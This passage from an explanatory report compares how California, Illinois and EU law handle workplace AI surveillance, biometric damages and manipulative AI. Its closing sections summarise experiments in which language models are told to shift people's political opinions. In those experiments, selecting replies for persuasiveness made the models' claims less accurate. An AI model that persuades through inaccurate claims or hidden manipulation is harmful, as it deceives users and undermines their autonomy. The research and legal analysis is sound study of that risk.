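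The law's main rule bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies on one "primarily" must have a person corroborate the decision, and may not use the system's output for the decision if that person can't corroborate it. The employer must also notify the worker in writing and, on request, describe the worker's data that the system used.

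The reviewer may corroborate a score with the same data that produced it. A manager could open the scanner log, see the ten-minute gap and confirm that the score of 92% was correct. This would catch a faulty calculation or a log that belonged to someone else, but it wouldn't address the worker's complaint that ten minutes in the toilet shouldn't count. An earlier version of the bill required an independent investigation, which would have given the reviewer more reason to consider that complaint.

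Legislators also removed coverage of independent contractors, workers' right to sue, and a ban on predicting workers' behaviour, beliefs or intentions to make decisions about their jobs. The California Senate's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), a press release from the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls the bill the first of its kind in the nation.

Under one strong provision that survived, an employer shown to have used an automated system to make a disciplinary decision has to prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. Unlike DHS, which judges its own justifications, the employer would have to convince California's Labor Commissioner or a court.

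AB 1883 is shorter and more absolute. According to CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), it bars employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict anyone's emotional state, or to collect neural data. The law defines neural data as information obtained by measuring central or peripheral nervous system activity, and excludes anything inferred from other sources. It contains no start date, so under California's usual rule it should take effect on 1 January 2027.

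The third law, AB 1331, bears most directly on the pauses in the warehouse. According to *California Passes New AI Regulations for the Workplace* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Employment Practices Solutions, it forbids employers from monitoring bathrooms, break rooms and other private areas, or collecting data on how often workers use them. Employers must also switch surveillance tools off during rest breaks. The scanner may still record a two-minute pause at a packing station, because the pause is not a rest break and does not happen in a private area.

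The warehouse software, with a few additions, would fare differently in the two places:

| What the software does | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Scores pauses with a fixed formula | Probably outside the AI Act, but the GDPR applies | Allowed, but a human must corroborate discipline that relies primarily on it |
| Scores workers with a trained model | High-risk, with the main duties from December 2027 | The same rule as for the formula |
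| Infers frustration from voices | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | Banned, possibly with an exception for safety |
| Infers frustration from typed messages | Outside the ban, but probably high-risk | Banned, with the same possible exception |
| Records visits to the toilet | No specific ban, but the GDPR may forbid it | Banned |
| Stores scores that no manager has used | High-risk if the system is AI | No review or notice under SB 947 |

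### Why a ban needs no proof of harm

An official who enforces a harm threshold has to prove or predict harm. To enforce AB 1883, a prosecutor only has to show that an employer used an AI surveillance tool on its employees and that the tool inferred emotions or collected neural data. It doesn't matter whether the employees felt distressed, whether the inferences were correct or whether anyone lost a job.

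When a legislature bans a practice, it decides the question of harm once for everybody. In an analysis of AB 1883, a California Assembly committee called the practices in the bill "particularly invasive and scientifically questionable". An employer can dispute that judgement while the bill is before the legislature, but not in each case after it passes. Illinois similarly lets workers claim damages over fingerprint time clocks without showing an injury.

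This suits harms that are hard to measure. Nobody has a good unit for the discomfort of having a machine judge your mood all day, but an inspector can read a headset's manual to find out whether it infers moods. Two inspectors would usually agree, and that kind of agreement is the main advantage people claim for counting deaths.

Classification under the AI Act has part of the same advantage, since the legislature has decided in advance that monitoring workers is risky. But under the filter, whether a system poses a significant risk is still decided case by case, unless it involves profiling. Employers can also still use a high-risk system, whereas a ban ends the practice if employers obey it.

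SB 947's rule on dismissals is only partly a ban. It requires no proof of injury, but its review and notice duties apply only when an employer relies "primarily" on a system to discipline or dismiss someone. Lawyers can argue about that word as they do about "principal basis" in the US federal policy. The warehouse manager has disciplined nobody, so those duties don't apply, even though the workers fear a low score.

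### What bans leave out

Employers may use any practice that the list of bans leaves out. AB 1883 originally covered inferences from the way people walk, facial recognition used for discipline, and guesses about traits such as religion and disability. Amendments removed these provisions, although SB 947 separately covers protected traits. None of the laws limits how closely an employer may track workers' speed during working time, and 72% of US firms in the OECD survey track it.

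Other parts of the package never passed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Workplace artificial intelligence tools* (2026) analyses AB 1898, which would have required employers to give workers 90 days' written notice before introducing a monitoring or decision tool. Tech Times UK's *California Targets AI Bosses With New Laws on Firings* (2026) reports that a bill to make employers disclose their use of AI died in the Assembly's appropriations committee. Without such notice, workers may not know that their employer is using a banned tool, which would make the ban hard to enforce.

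Lansing describes *Bossware Comes to California*, a report by a coalition of research and labour groups that collected first-hand accounts from 25 workers in several industries. The coalition considers the new laws far from comprehensive and wants a right to appeal and a right to know about the software. With only 25 accounts, the report can't establish how common these practices are, though it can identify some that the laws miss.

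Both SB 947 and AB 1883 exempt work on aircraft and on defence, space or national-security products, where a federal law or contract makes the tool reasonably necessary. AB 1883 also has an unclear clause on safety. According to the Assembly committee, the April version of the bill allowed surveillance tools to be used for safety only if they did not use AI to make the forbidden inferences. Under the enacted text, the ban does not stop an employer from using a tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet" the banned description. An employer could read this as permission to infer emotions whenever safety is the reason. If courts agree, a company might defend using a headset that detects anger as a way to prevent fights.

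Each law sets a modest penalty of $500 per violation (a maximum under AB 1883) without defining a violation. A company with 10,000 warehouse workers could owe $5 million if each worker counts separately, or $500 if the system counts once. Courts can also award punitive damages and lawyers' fees in suits brought by the authorities. But the Senate's appropriations committee removed workers' own right to sue, according to *AB 1883 (Bryan, D-Los Angeles)*, a page from the California Hospital Association, an opponent of the bill. Enforcement will depend on how many cases the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors have time for.

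A ban can also cover too much. A crisis helpline might, at its staff's request, use software to notice when they are becoming distressed. AB 1883 makes no exception for consent, so the helpline would have to argue that the monitoring is a matter of safety. A harm threshold would probably let it keep the software. It can also be unclear whether a ban applies. Tech Times UK reports that nurses at the health company Kaiser Permanente said automated systems rated how their voices sounded to patients. A rating for warmth looks like a judgement about emotion, but the supplier could call it a measure of speaking style.

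### Employers' reasons, and what consultation changes

Most employers have ordinary reasons for monitoring. According to McNerney's press release, which argues for restrictions, employers use AI to raise productivity and cut costs. Eurofound adds risk management and, in finance and transport, regulatory compliance. A lorry company, for example, has to record driving hours so that tired drivers stop. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that employers must have a system for measuring daily working time, partly because workers can't easily prove unpaid overtime without one. A general ban on time tracking would therefore remove a protection for workers.

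Software may also treat people more consistently than a supervisor with favourites. In the OECD survey, 60% of managers who used these tools thought their own decisions had improved. US managers commonly believed that the tools reduced bias, while managers in Europe and Japan were more likely to say that the tools had no effect on bias or increased it. Nearly two-thirds of managers using the tools had at least one concern about them. The most common concern was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision (28%), and 27% could not follow the software's logic. Managers have little reason to criticise tools they use themselves, so these concerns carry some weight.

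BusinessEurope (2023), the European employers' federation, argues that uncertainty about regulation already discourages firms from adopting AI. It wants the Commission to leave companies room to develop their own approaches, and suggests that employers and unions discuss a code of ethical principles that they could adapt over time. A code could be revised faster than a statute to cover a new kind of headset. But an employer could abandon it when it became inconvenient, so it would do little to prevent domination unless someone else could enforce it.

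Some evidence suggests that talking to workers changes which software they end up with. Milanez (2025), in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, ran a laboratory experiment for the OECD in three German manufacturing firms. Workers tried a simulated system that the researchers could adjust to change productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council members, who represent employees in German firms, then discussed the design. They agreed on versions that they judged would keep the productivity gains while improving the work.

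This result rests on what participants thought of a simulation, so it is weaker evidence than Aloisi and De Stefano suggest when they cite it as showing that consultation preserved productivity and improved jobs. Nobody has shown that the chosen designs would do as well over a year of real shifts, and Milanez calls for larger studies in other industries and countries.

Germany is also an unusually favourable place to test consultation. Works councils there have a legal right to agree terms before an employer introduces technology to monitor performance, so managers have a strong reason to listen. Almost two-thirds of firms in the OECD survey said they consulted workers about these tools, but this could have ranged from designing them together to sending an email a week before they were introduced. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that workers have no real influence if they learn about a system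 shortly before it is installed, and that unions should be able to bargain over whether to introduce it and how it works.

SB 947 leaves room for such bargaining by letting a union waive the whole law in a collective agreement, provided the agreement sets out pay and working conditions and "provides protection from algorithmic management". The law doesn't specify how much protection. A strong union could use the clause to win a limit on targets, which SB 947 doesn't contain, but workers with a weak union might lose the human check on dismissals and get only a vague promise of fairness in return.

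## Illinois fingerprint lawsuits: damages without proof of injury

California's 2026 workplace laws depend on officials to enforce them, because legislators removed workers' right to sue. Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act, by contrast, lets people sue a private company that mishandles their fingerprints, voiceprints or scans of their eyes, hands or face. They don't have to prove that the mishandling harmed them.

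Before collecting this data, a company must tell people in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a signed release. It generally needs consent to share the data, and it must publish a schedule for destroying it. The Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/20* sets damages at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Someone who proves a larger loss may recover that amount instead, and the company may also have to pay the winner's legal fees.

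Because damages are a fixed sum, courts don't have to put a dollar value on the harm. A worker whose employer keeps a copy of their thumbprint has no hospital bills or lost wages to show a judge, as a worker with a broken wrist would. If the law paid only for proven losses, most of these claims would be worth nothing, and companies would have little reason to ask for consent.

### A thumbprint at an amusement park

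In 2014 Stacy Rosenbach bought her 14-year-old son, Alexander, a season pass to a Six Flags amusement park near Chicago. He scanned his thumb to collect the pass during a school trip. Six Flags kept his thumbprint even though he never went back. The Illinois Supreme Court's *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corp* (2019) recounts the family's complaint that the company gave them no written notice and got no release.

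Six Flags argued that the plaintiff could not sue because he had suffered no actual injury. An appeals court agreed, calling a violation without further harm "technical". The Illinois Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act gives a right to sue to anyone "aggrieved", and for more than a century Illinois courts had used that word for people whose legal rights had been violated, whether or not they lost money. The court added that people cannot replace a stolen fingerprint as they can a social security number, and that the law could not prevent injuries if people had to wait for one before suing.

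The ruling covers one of the situations that counting injuries misses, in which somebody holds a record but has not misused it. The plaintiff did not have to show that Six Flags had done anything with Alexander's thumbprint or ever would.

But the Act gives people only a right to notice and to refuse, and its definition of a release includes one that an employee signs as a condition of employment. A warehouse company can tell its workers to sign or leave, and then lawfully take their fingerprints every morning. The Act also covers only biometric data, so it applies to the warehouse's fingerprint clock but not to its log of workers' pauses. And because it binds only private entities, it doesn't restrict immigration officers' use of face recognition.

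### Every scan a violation

*Rosenbach* established that people could sue without further injury, but it did not settle how many violations they could claim. That question came up in a case against the hamburger chain White Castle, whose employees scanned their fingerprints to open their pay stubs and work computers. Latrina Cothron, a restaurant manager, alleged that the company had not asked for her consent until 2018. White Castle replied that any violation had happened in 2008, with the first scan after the Act took effect, so she had sued too late.

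In *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc.* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court ruled 4–3 for Cothron. The majority reasoned that the system has to capture a fingerprint again to compare it with the stored one, so every scan without consent was a new violation. The dissenters thought that people lose control of a fingerprint only once, because scans after the first gave the company no new information.

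The damages are a product of three numbers:

*total = people × violations per person × sum per violation*

White Castle estimated that total damages could exceed $17 billion for as many as 9,500 current and former workers, or about $1.8 million each. Justice David Overstreet's dissent showed how one worker's damages could grow that large. Someone who scans a fingerprint to use a computer every working day and to open a pay stub every week makes 300 scans in a 50-week year, or 1,500 over the five-year claim period. The table calculates damages for the same 9,500 workers using different units.

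| What counts as one violation | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The fingerprint system as a whole | 1 × $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Each worker | 9,500 × $1,000 | $9.5 million |
| Each worker, counting collection and disclosure separately | 9,500 × 2 × $1,000 | $19 million |
| The same, if White Castle was reckless | 9,500 × 2 × $5,000 | $95 million |
| Each scan, if everyone scanned 1,500 times | 9,500 × 1,500 × $1,000 | $14.25 billion |

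The workers were treated the same way in every row. In the top row, breaking the law would probably cost White Castle less than paying a lawyer to draft the consent form, while in the bottom row it could destroy the company. Counting violations per scan instead of per worker multiplies the total by 1,500, whereas treating them as reckless instead of negligent multiplies it by only five.

Overstreet also pointed out that if every scan counts, an employer that used a worker's fingerprint for logging in could owe thousands of times as much as a company that deliberately sold the same print to a stranger, which might owe $5,000. Workers would also gain by waiting to sue while the scans piled up. The federal appeals court that referred the case, however, had worried that if only the first scan counted, a company already in breach would have little reason to start complying. The dissenters answered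 that courts can order a company to stop, and that it would still owe damages for each new employee.

The majority tried to soften the result by noting that the Act says a winner "may" recover damages. A trial judge could therefore choose an amount that compensates workers and deters companies without bankrupting the defendant. That is sensible, but it gives up much of the advantage of a fixed sum, because a judge who can award anything from a few million dollars to $17 billion has to estimate the harm.

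A case against the railway BNSF had already shown how uncertain total damages could be. In 2022 a federal jury found that BNSF had violated the Act 45,600 times, once for each truck driver in the class, and the judge awarded $228 million. The drivers' lawyers argued for 136,800 violations, which would have raised the award to $684 million. In 2023 the judge set the award aside because damages were discretionary, and BNSF later settled for $75 million. White Castle settled in 2024 for about $9.4 million, close to $1,000 per worker.

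### One recovery per person

The justices in *Cothron* had suggested that the legislature clarify how courts should assess damages, and it did so in August 2024. Under the amended Act, a company that repeatedly takes the same biometric data from the same person by the same method commits a single violation, for which that person can get "at most, one recovery". A similar limit applies to repeated disclosures to the same recipient.

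Duffy, Ortiz and Moore (2026), in *Steps For Employers After 7th Circ. BIPA Retroactivity Ruling*, warn employers that the amendment does not always cap damages at one award per worker. A company that takes both fingerprints and face scans might owe damages for each. The amendment also doesn't expressly limit damages for failing to publish a destruction policy, profiting from the data or failing to protect it with reasonable care.

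The legislature did not say whether the limit applied to lawsuits already under way. Three federal trial judges decided that it didn't, one of them after vacating an earlier decision, according to Paul Hastings' *7th Circuit Confirms BIPA Amendment Has Retroactive Application*. Under Illinois law, the answer depended on whether the change was substantive or procedural. An appeals judge remarked in February 2026 that "billions of dollars of consequences turn on how we label the change," according to Law360's *Reginald Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*.

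On 1 April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, ruled that the amendment was procedural and applied its limit to pending cases. The court reasoned that the amendment changed only what people could recover after a violation, not companies' duties. Reginald Clay, a truck driver, had alleged about 1,500 fingerprint scans at a railway's premises, which would have been worth $7.5 million at $5,000 each. Under the amendment, he can recover at most $5,000 in fixed damages for those scans.

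Illinois state courts don't have to follow this ruling, because the Seventh Circuit was only predicting how the Illinois Supreme Court would read Illinois law. Duffy and colleagues note that smaller claims may no longer meet the minimum value for a federal case, which is $75,000 in many individual suits. The decision could therefore send claims like Clay's to state courts, which could calculate damages per scan again.

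Damages counted per person can still add up to billions of dollars. *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (Young, 2026) reports on a class action over the iPhone's Photos app, which groups pictures by the faces in them. As many as 6.5 million people could seek $5,000 each, for a total of $32.5 billion. Apple says it can't access the numerical descriptions the app makes of faces and doesn't know who appears in an album. At the end of July, the Seventh Circuit refused to hear Apple's appeal against the decision to let the users sue as a group.

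A total that grows with the number of people is at least defensible, because a practice that affects millions is a bigger problem than one that affects a few. It also covers losses too small for anyone to sue over alone. But the $32.5 billion doesn't measure how much each person lost, because the legislature chose the $5,000 before the iPhone had a face-grouping feature.

### When a false record does no harm

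The US Constitution allows federal courts to hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered, or is about to suffer, a concrete harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court applied this rule to a lawsuit against a credit agency that had marked people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers.

TransUnion compared customers' names with a government list of people with whom Americans may not do business. It checked only first and last names, so it flagged many people who merely shared a name with someone on the list. A car dealership refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez after seeing the alert on his credit report, which is how he learned of it. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files. Federal credit law allows fixed damages of $100 to $1,000 for wilful violations, and the jury awarded each of them $984.22 plus a much larger amount in punitive damages.

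The Supreme Court split the class by five votes to four. The 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to potential creditors during the period in question could claim damages for the false alerts. The other 6,332 could not, because nobody had shown that an outsider saw theirs. Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared their files to an insulting letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer. The risk that TransUnion would send the alerts later could justify a court order to prevent it, but not damages, unless the risk itself caused some further harm.

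The drawer comparison works less well for a company whose business is sending out its files. Justice Clarence Thomas pointed out in dissent that TransUnion had sent nearly a quarter of the class's alerts to creditors in seven months. In republican terms, the other 6,332 people were at the mercy of whoever next asked for their file, and most of them could do little about it. Under the majority's rule, that dependence is not a harm until someone asks for the file.

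*TransUnion* limits only the cases that federal courts can hear. Thomas suggested that the company might regret its victory, since such cases could move to state courts with looser rules. Fingerprint cases have often survived in federal court as well. In *Bryant v. Compass Group* (2020), a case about a vending machine that took fingerprints, the Seventh Circuit held that losing the chance to make an informed choice about one's own biometric data was a concrete injury. In December 2021, six months after *TransUnion*, the same court allowed Cothron's case to proceed.

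### Europe: some damage, however slight

The EU's GDPR lets people claim compensation for "non-material" damage, such as distress. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice had to decide how much distress a claim requires. The Austrian postal service had used an algorithm to guess which political parties people might favour, and had linked one man with a party he found offensive. It had not shared this guess with anyone. The man said he felt upset and exposed, and asked for €1,000.

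The court ruled that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation. The man had to show that the breach caused him damage. But member states can't require the damage to reach a minimum level of seriousness, so an Austrian judge could not dismiss his claim merely because his distress was minor. Compensation must cover the damage in full but not include a punitive amount.

His claim would probably have failed under the reasoning in *TransUnion* because no outsider saw the guess. If Illinois protected political profiles as it protects fingerprints, he wouldn't have needed to describe his feelings. The European rule avoids both results, but it requires courts to decide which feelings count as damage.

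After hackers published data about millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that a well-founded fear of misuse could count as damage. A month later it ruled that a purely hypothetical risk did not, in a case where a shop had handed a customer's papers to the wrong person and got them back within half an hour, apparently before that person had read them. In October 2024 the court accepted that losing control of personal data for a limited time can be damage, even without any further tangible consequence.

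In *Quirin Privatbank* (September 2025), a bank employee sent a message about a job applicant's salary negotiations to someone else who knew the applicant. The court ruled that fear or annoyance could count as damage, provided the applicant showed that the breach had caused those feelings and their negative consequences. It also ruled that a court can't reduce the compensation just because it has ordered the bank not to repeat the breach.

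In *juris* (April 2024), a lawyer kept receiving advertising after objecting to it. The court held that several breaches in the same processing operation don't in themselves raise the compensation, which depends on the damage and not the number of breaches. This avoids the problem in *Cothron*, where damages could multiply with each scan. In *Scalable Capital* (June 2024), which concerned stolen customer data, the court held that damage from a data breach is not by its nature less significant than physical injury. A harm threshold that counts physical injuries but leaves out privacy rests on the opposite assumption.

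Damages can still be low. In November 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 for a Facebook user who had lost control of data that strangers copied from the site. Roughly six million Germans were in the same position, so the total would be €600 million if all of them claimed, but each would have to decide whether €100 was worth the trouble. The European rule also works badly for secret surveillance, because people who don't know that a system has profiled them feel neither fear nor annoyance. Loss of control might still give them a claim once they find out.

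### Seven kinds of privacy harm

The American law professors Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove think courts reject privacy claims partly because they recognise too few kinds of harm. Their 2022 paper *Privacy Harms* distinguishes seven: physical, economic, reputational, psychological, discrimination, relationship and autonomy harms. The definition of catastrophic risk in California's frontier AI law covers physical harm, and economic harm only if it involves property.

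Citron and Solove divide autonomy harms further:

- coercion, which impairs people's freedom to act or choose
- manipulation, which exerts undue influence over their behaviour
- failure to inform them, so that they can't make a proper choice
- thwarted expectations, when a company breaks its assurances about data
- lack of control over what happens to their data
- chilling effects, when people avoid lawful activities for fear of the consequences

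Collecting Alexander's thumbprint involved at least a failure to inform and a lack of control. The shopper who hides a search for an engagement ring and the warehouse worker who skips a break both experience a chilling effect. Listing these harms makes it harder for a judge to say that nothing happened to these people.

The classification is less useful for deciding how much harm occurred, because it puts losing control of a shoe size in the same category as losing control of a medical file. Some of the categories also come close to restating the breach. If failing to inform someone is itself a harm, every violation of a duty to give notice causes harm by definition, and requiring proof of harm no longer screens out any of those claims.

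Citron and Solove don't think every lawsuit should require proof of harm. They argue that a court needs to know what people lost if the suit is meant to compensate them, but that a violation alone may be enough if the suit is meant to deter companies. This distinction applies to the Illinois cases, where the Illinois Supreme Court relied heavily on deterrence. Damages meant to deter should depend on what makes companies comply, and that doesn't require a separate payment for every scan.

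### Who gets the money

Business groups object that damages without injury mainly enrich lawyers. According to Overstreet's second dissent in *Cothron*, the groups counted more than 1,700 cases under the Act since 2019 and found none in which a plaintiff alleged a data breach or identity theft. Overstreet argued that the threat of enormous damages lets plaintiffs extract huge settlements. A company facing a $17 billion claim may well settle even if it expects to win. Overstreet also cited a report that filings in state courts rose 65% in the two months after the court's decision.

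The law is meant to stop companies from collecting biometric data carelessly, so the absence of breaches could mean either that it works or that the danger was always small. Anyone who judges the danger by breaches alone also assumes that theft is the only harm that matters, a view the Illinois Supreme Court had rejected in *Rosenbach*.

Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a lawsuit over its photo-tagging feature. About 1.6 million people in Illinois filed claims and were due at least $345 each, while the lawyers received $97.5 million. The users together got more than five times as much as the lawyers, though each lawyer got far more than any user. Most eligible people got nothing because they never filed a claim. But without the lawyers' share, probably no one would have spent years suing Facebook for $345.

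The law has probably changed some companies' behaviour. Facebook shut down its face recognition system in 2021 and said it would delete more than a billion people's face templates. It cited wider public concerns and uncertain regulation, so the lawsuit wasn't the only reason. The law also has drawbacks for consumers. Sony doesn't sell its robot dog Aibo in Illinois, because the dog recognises its owners' faces.

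In Texas, only the state attorney general can sue under the biometric law, which dates from 2009 and allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. No attorney general brought a case under it until 2022. In 2024 Facebook's parent company, Meta, agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion, more than twice the Illinois settlement, but the money went to the state instead of the people whose faces Facebook had scanned.

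## The EU ban on manipulative AI and the tests for persuasion

Illinois lets people claim damages over a fingerprint scan without proving that it harmed them. By contrast, the EU's ban on manipulative AI, in Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, is meant to protect people's autonomy and well-being, but it applies only if the manipulation also causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm of some other kind.

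### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

In 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum distinguished manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Persuasion gives people reasons or incentives that they can weigh and reject. Coercion leaves them only one acceptable option. Manipulation interferes with how they decide without their noticing, so they act on someone else's reasons while thinking the decision is their own.

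Suppose the warehouse manager wants people to stay late. Telling them that late shifts pay double is persuasion, and threatening to dismiss anyone who goes home is coercion. Workers who give in to the threat still think clearly and know why they stayed. Now suppose the scheduling app waits until a worker is a few dollars short of a round total for the week and then offers another hour, because people find it hard to stop just before a goal. On this account, the offer is manipulation if the worker doesn't know why it came at that moment, even though everything in the message is true and the worker can refuse.

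A manipulated decision can even be a good one. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum imagine someone who loves martinis, worries about gaining weight and plans an evening of drinking. Friends secretly agree to post articles about the calories in alcohol where the person will see them, and the person decides not to drink. That decision is better by the drinker's own standards, but the friends still manipulated it.

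Other philosophers think manipulation can happen in the open, as in a blatant guilt trip. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum reply that people who recognise a guilt trip can take it into account like any other pressure. A rival theory doesn't require the influence to be hidden. It treats manipulation as careless influence, which roughly means that the manipulator wants a result and doesn't care whether the other person has good reasons to go along with it. This theory fits chatbots fairly well, because a company can train a model to change people's minds without training it to do so honestly.

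### The parts of the ban

The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and authorities have to assess each case separately, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's page *Prohibited practices*. Two days later, the European Commission published its interpretation, *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. Like the draft guidelines on high-risk systems, these are not binding, as the Commission acknowledges in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

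Once a company has put an AI system on the market or somebody has started using it, the ban depends on four things:

- The technique. The system must use subliminal techniques, which people cannot consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. An image that flashes past too quickly to notice is subliminal, and a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice is deceptive.
- The distortion of behaviour. The technique must have the aim or the effect of "materially distorting" what people do. The Commission excludes minor influence and lawful persuasion.
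- The impaired decision. The distortion must work by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have. An informed decision requires an understanding of the options, their risks and benefits and, where relevant, how the AI might affect the choice.
- The significant harm. The resulting behaviour must cause significant harm to the person or to others, or be reasonably likely to.

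All four must be present, and the technique must plausibly cause the decision that leads to the harm. Impaired judgement is therefore necessary for the ban to apply, but not sufficient. A system could trick millions of people into decisions they would not otherwise have made and remain legal under this article if those decisions were unlikely to cause significant harm.

The ban can apply even if nobody intends the manipulation, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also notes. The Commission gives the example of a system that learns to manipulate because its training data contain many instances of it. The word "purposefully" therefore describes the technique, not anyone's state of mind. However, the ban doesn't apply if the manipulation is incidental and the provider has taken suitable precautions.

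The Act also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist, which Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would call coercion. So the law covers more techniques than their definition of manipulation does, but whether a technique is banned also depends on its consequences, which are not part of their definition. The same article of the Act bans emotion recognition at work regardless of its consequences.

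### What counts as significant harm

The Act doesn't define significant harm. The Commission recognises physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and broader harm to society may compound these in certain cases. Officials should consider how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable those people are, how long the harm lasts and whether it is reversible. Bruises and temporary discomfort are normally too minor to count as significant.

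Loss of autonomy isn't on this list. Psychological harm comes closest, but the Commission describes it as damage to mental health and to psychological and emotional well-being. People can lose control of a decision without becoming ill or unhappy, as the martini drinker might.

Two chatbots in the guidelines show how much depends on the harm condition. The first is a well-being chatbot designed to keep people healthy. It exploits some users' vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise excessively without rest or water, which they would not otherwise have done and which could cause a heart attack. The ban applies if the provider failed to take suitable precautions, even if it did not intend any of this.

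The other chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. They may feel stressed and unwell for a while, but the Commission thinks the long-term health benefits outweigh this, so the chatbot is not likely to cause significant harm and the ban doesn't apply. Elsewhere in the guidelines, the Commission says subliminal language teaching isn't manipulative if users know about it and freely agree to it. In the smoking example, it relies on the health benefits and doesn't mention consent.

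If the smokers did not agree, the chatbot treats them much as the friends treated the martini drinker. Its method is arguably worse, since an article about calories at least contains a reason not to drink.

The harm condition has a sensible rationale. A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission argues that prohibitions with such large fines should have a narrow scope. Ordinary advertising also works partly on people's emotions. Without the harm condition, a regulator could threaten a fitness app with a fine of this size for using flattery to get its users to exercise more.

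The condition works badly for small losses that add up. The Commission counts the number of victims as a factor, but it also says the effects on individuals must be "material and significant in each case". Suppose a shopping assistant manipulates 10 million people into each spending €3 a month more than they would have chosen to. Together they lose €360 million a year, but each person loses only €36, which is hardly a significant financial harm to most people.

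The ban is also hard to apply to elections, because a chatbot that tricks people into voting for a candidate they would otherwise have rejected doesn't make them poorer or sicker. It arguably harms the electorate as a whole, and the Act's recitals mention democracy, but the Commission treats harm to society mainly as something that can aggravate other kinds of harm. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems intended to influence elections or how people vote, without requiring proof of harm. That covers part of the gap, but the postponement of the high-risk duties applies here too, and general-purpose chatbots usually aren't intended to influence votes.

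Consumer law deals with the shopping assistant better. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to lead an average consumer to a purchasing decision they would not otherwise have made. The Commission confirms that the directive does not require significant harm. The Digital Services Act also forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users. EU law therefore covers some manipulation that injures nobody, but the protection is weakest where nothing is for sale and the manipulation happens in a private conversation with a chatbot.

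### How far a chatbot can move opinions

A regulator applying Article 5(1)(a) needs evidence that a system impairs people's decisions. The Commission accepts effects that have not happened yet if an objective assessment using existing scientific methods shows they are likely. Most experiments so far test whether people change their minds, which is a simpler question.

The largest is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* that December. In three experiments, 76,977 people in the UK discussed politics with one of 19 language models. The researchers told the model to persuade each participant of a position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The effect is the difference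 between the average final opinion in this group and in a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok-3. Talking to a model was 41–52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by one. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the initial effect remained. The researchers also tested what makes a model more persuasive:

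| Change | Extra effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Using a second model to choose the most persuasive replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
| Giving the model personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

The models in this study are old now, but its comparison of methods still matters for thresholds. A small model that anyone can download became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when a second model chose its replies. A computing threshold like California's would therefore miss a small model adapted for propaganda. The small effect of personal information is surprising, because the Commission uses messages tailored to an individual's data as an example of a manipulative technique.

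The second model scores at least 12 possible replies at each turn and picks the one it predicts will change the person's opinion most. This comes close to the definition of careless influence, because the choice doesn't depend on whether the reply is true or whether the person would accept it after some thought.

Models were most persuasive when instructed to use facts. With that instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Honest persuasion is supposed to work by presenting facts, but when the researchers checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims, they found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

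The 100-point scale can't distinguish these cases. Suppose two people move from 40 to 52 after a conversation about rent control. One learned three true facts about housing supply, and the other believed three invented statistics. The scale records a 12-point effect for both, although only the first made an informed decision. The participants were also volunteers paid to talk about politics, so people who can close the chat whenever they like may well be harder to persuade.

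The later paper *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports effects on what people do, not only on their opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) finds that models are more persuasive than skilled human persuaders. Both results make the risk more serious, since Article 5(1)(a) is about behaviour. But neither getting someone to sign a petition nor outperforming a human expert shows that a model bypassed anyone's reasoning.

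### Counting manipulative tactics

Google DeepMind has tried to measure manipulation itself. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They distinguish process harm, which manipulation always causes because it undermines a person's ability to reason, from outcome harm, which depends on whether the person ends up worse off. In these terms, a practice must involve both kinds of harm to fall under the ban in Article 5(1)(a).

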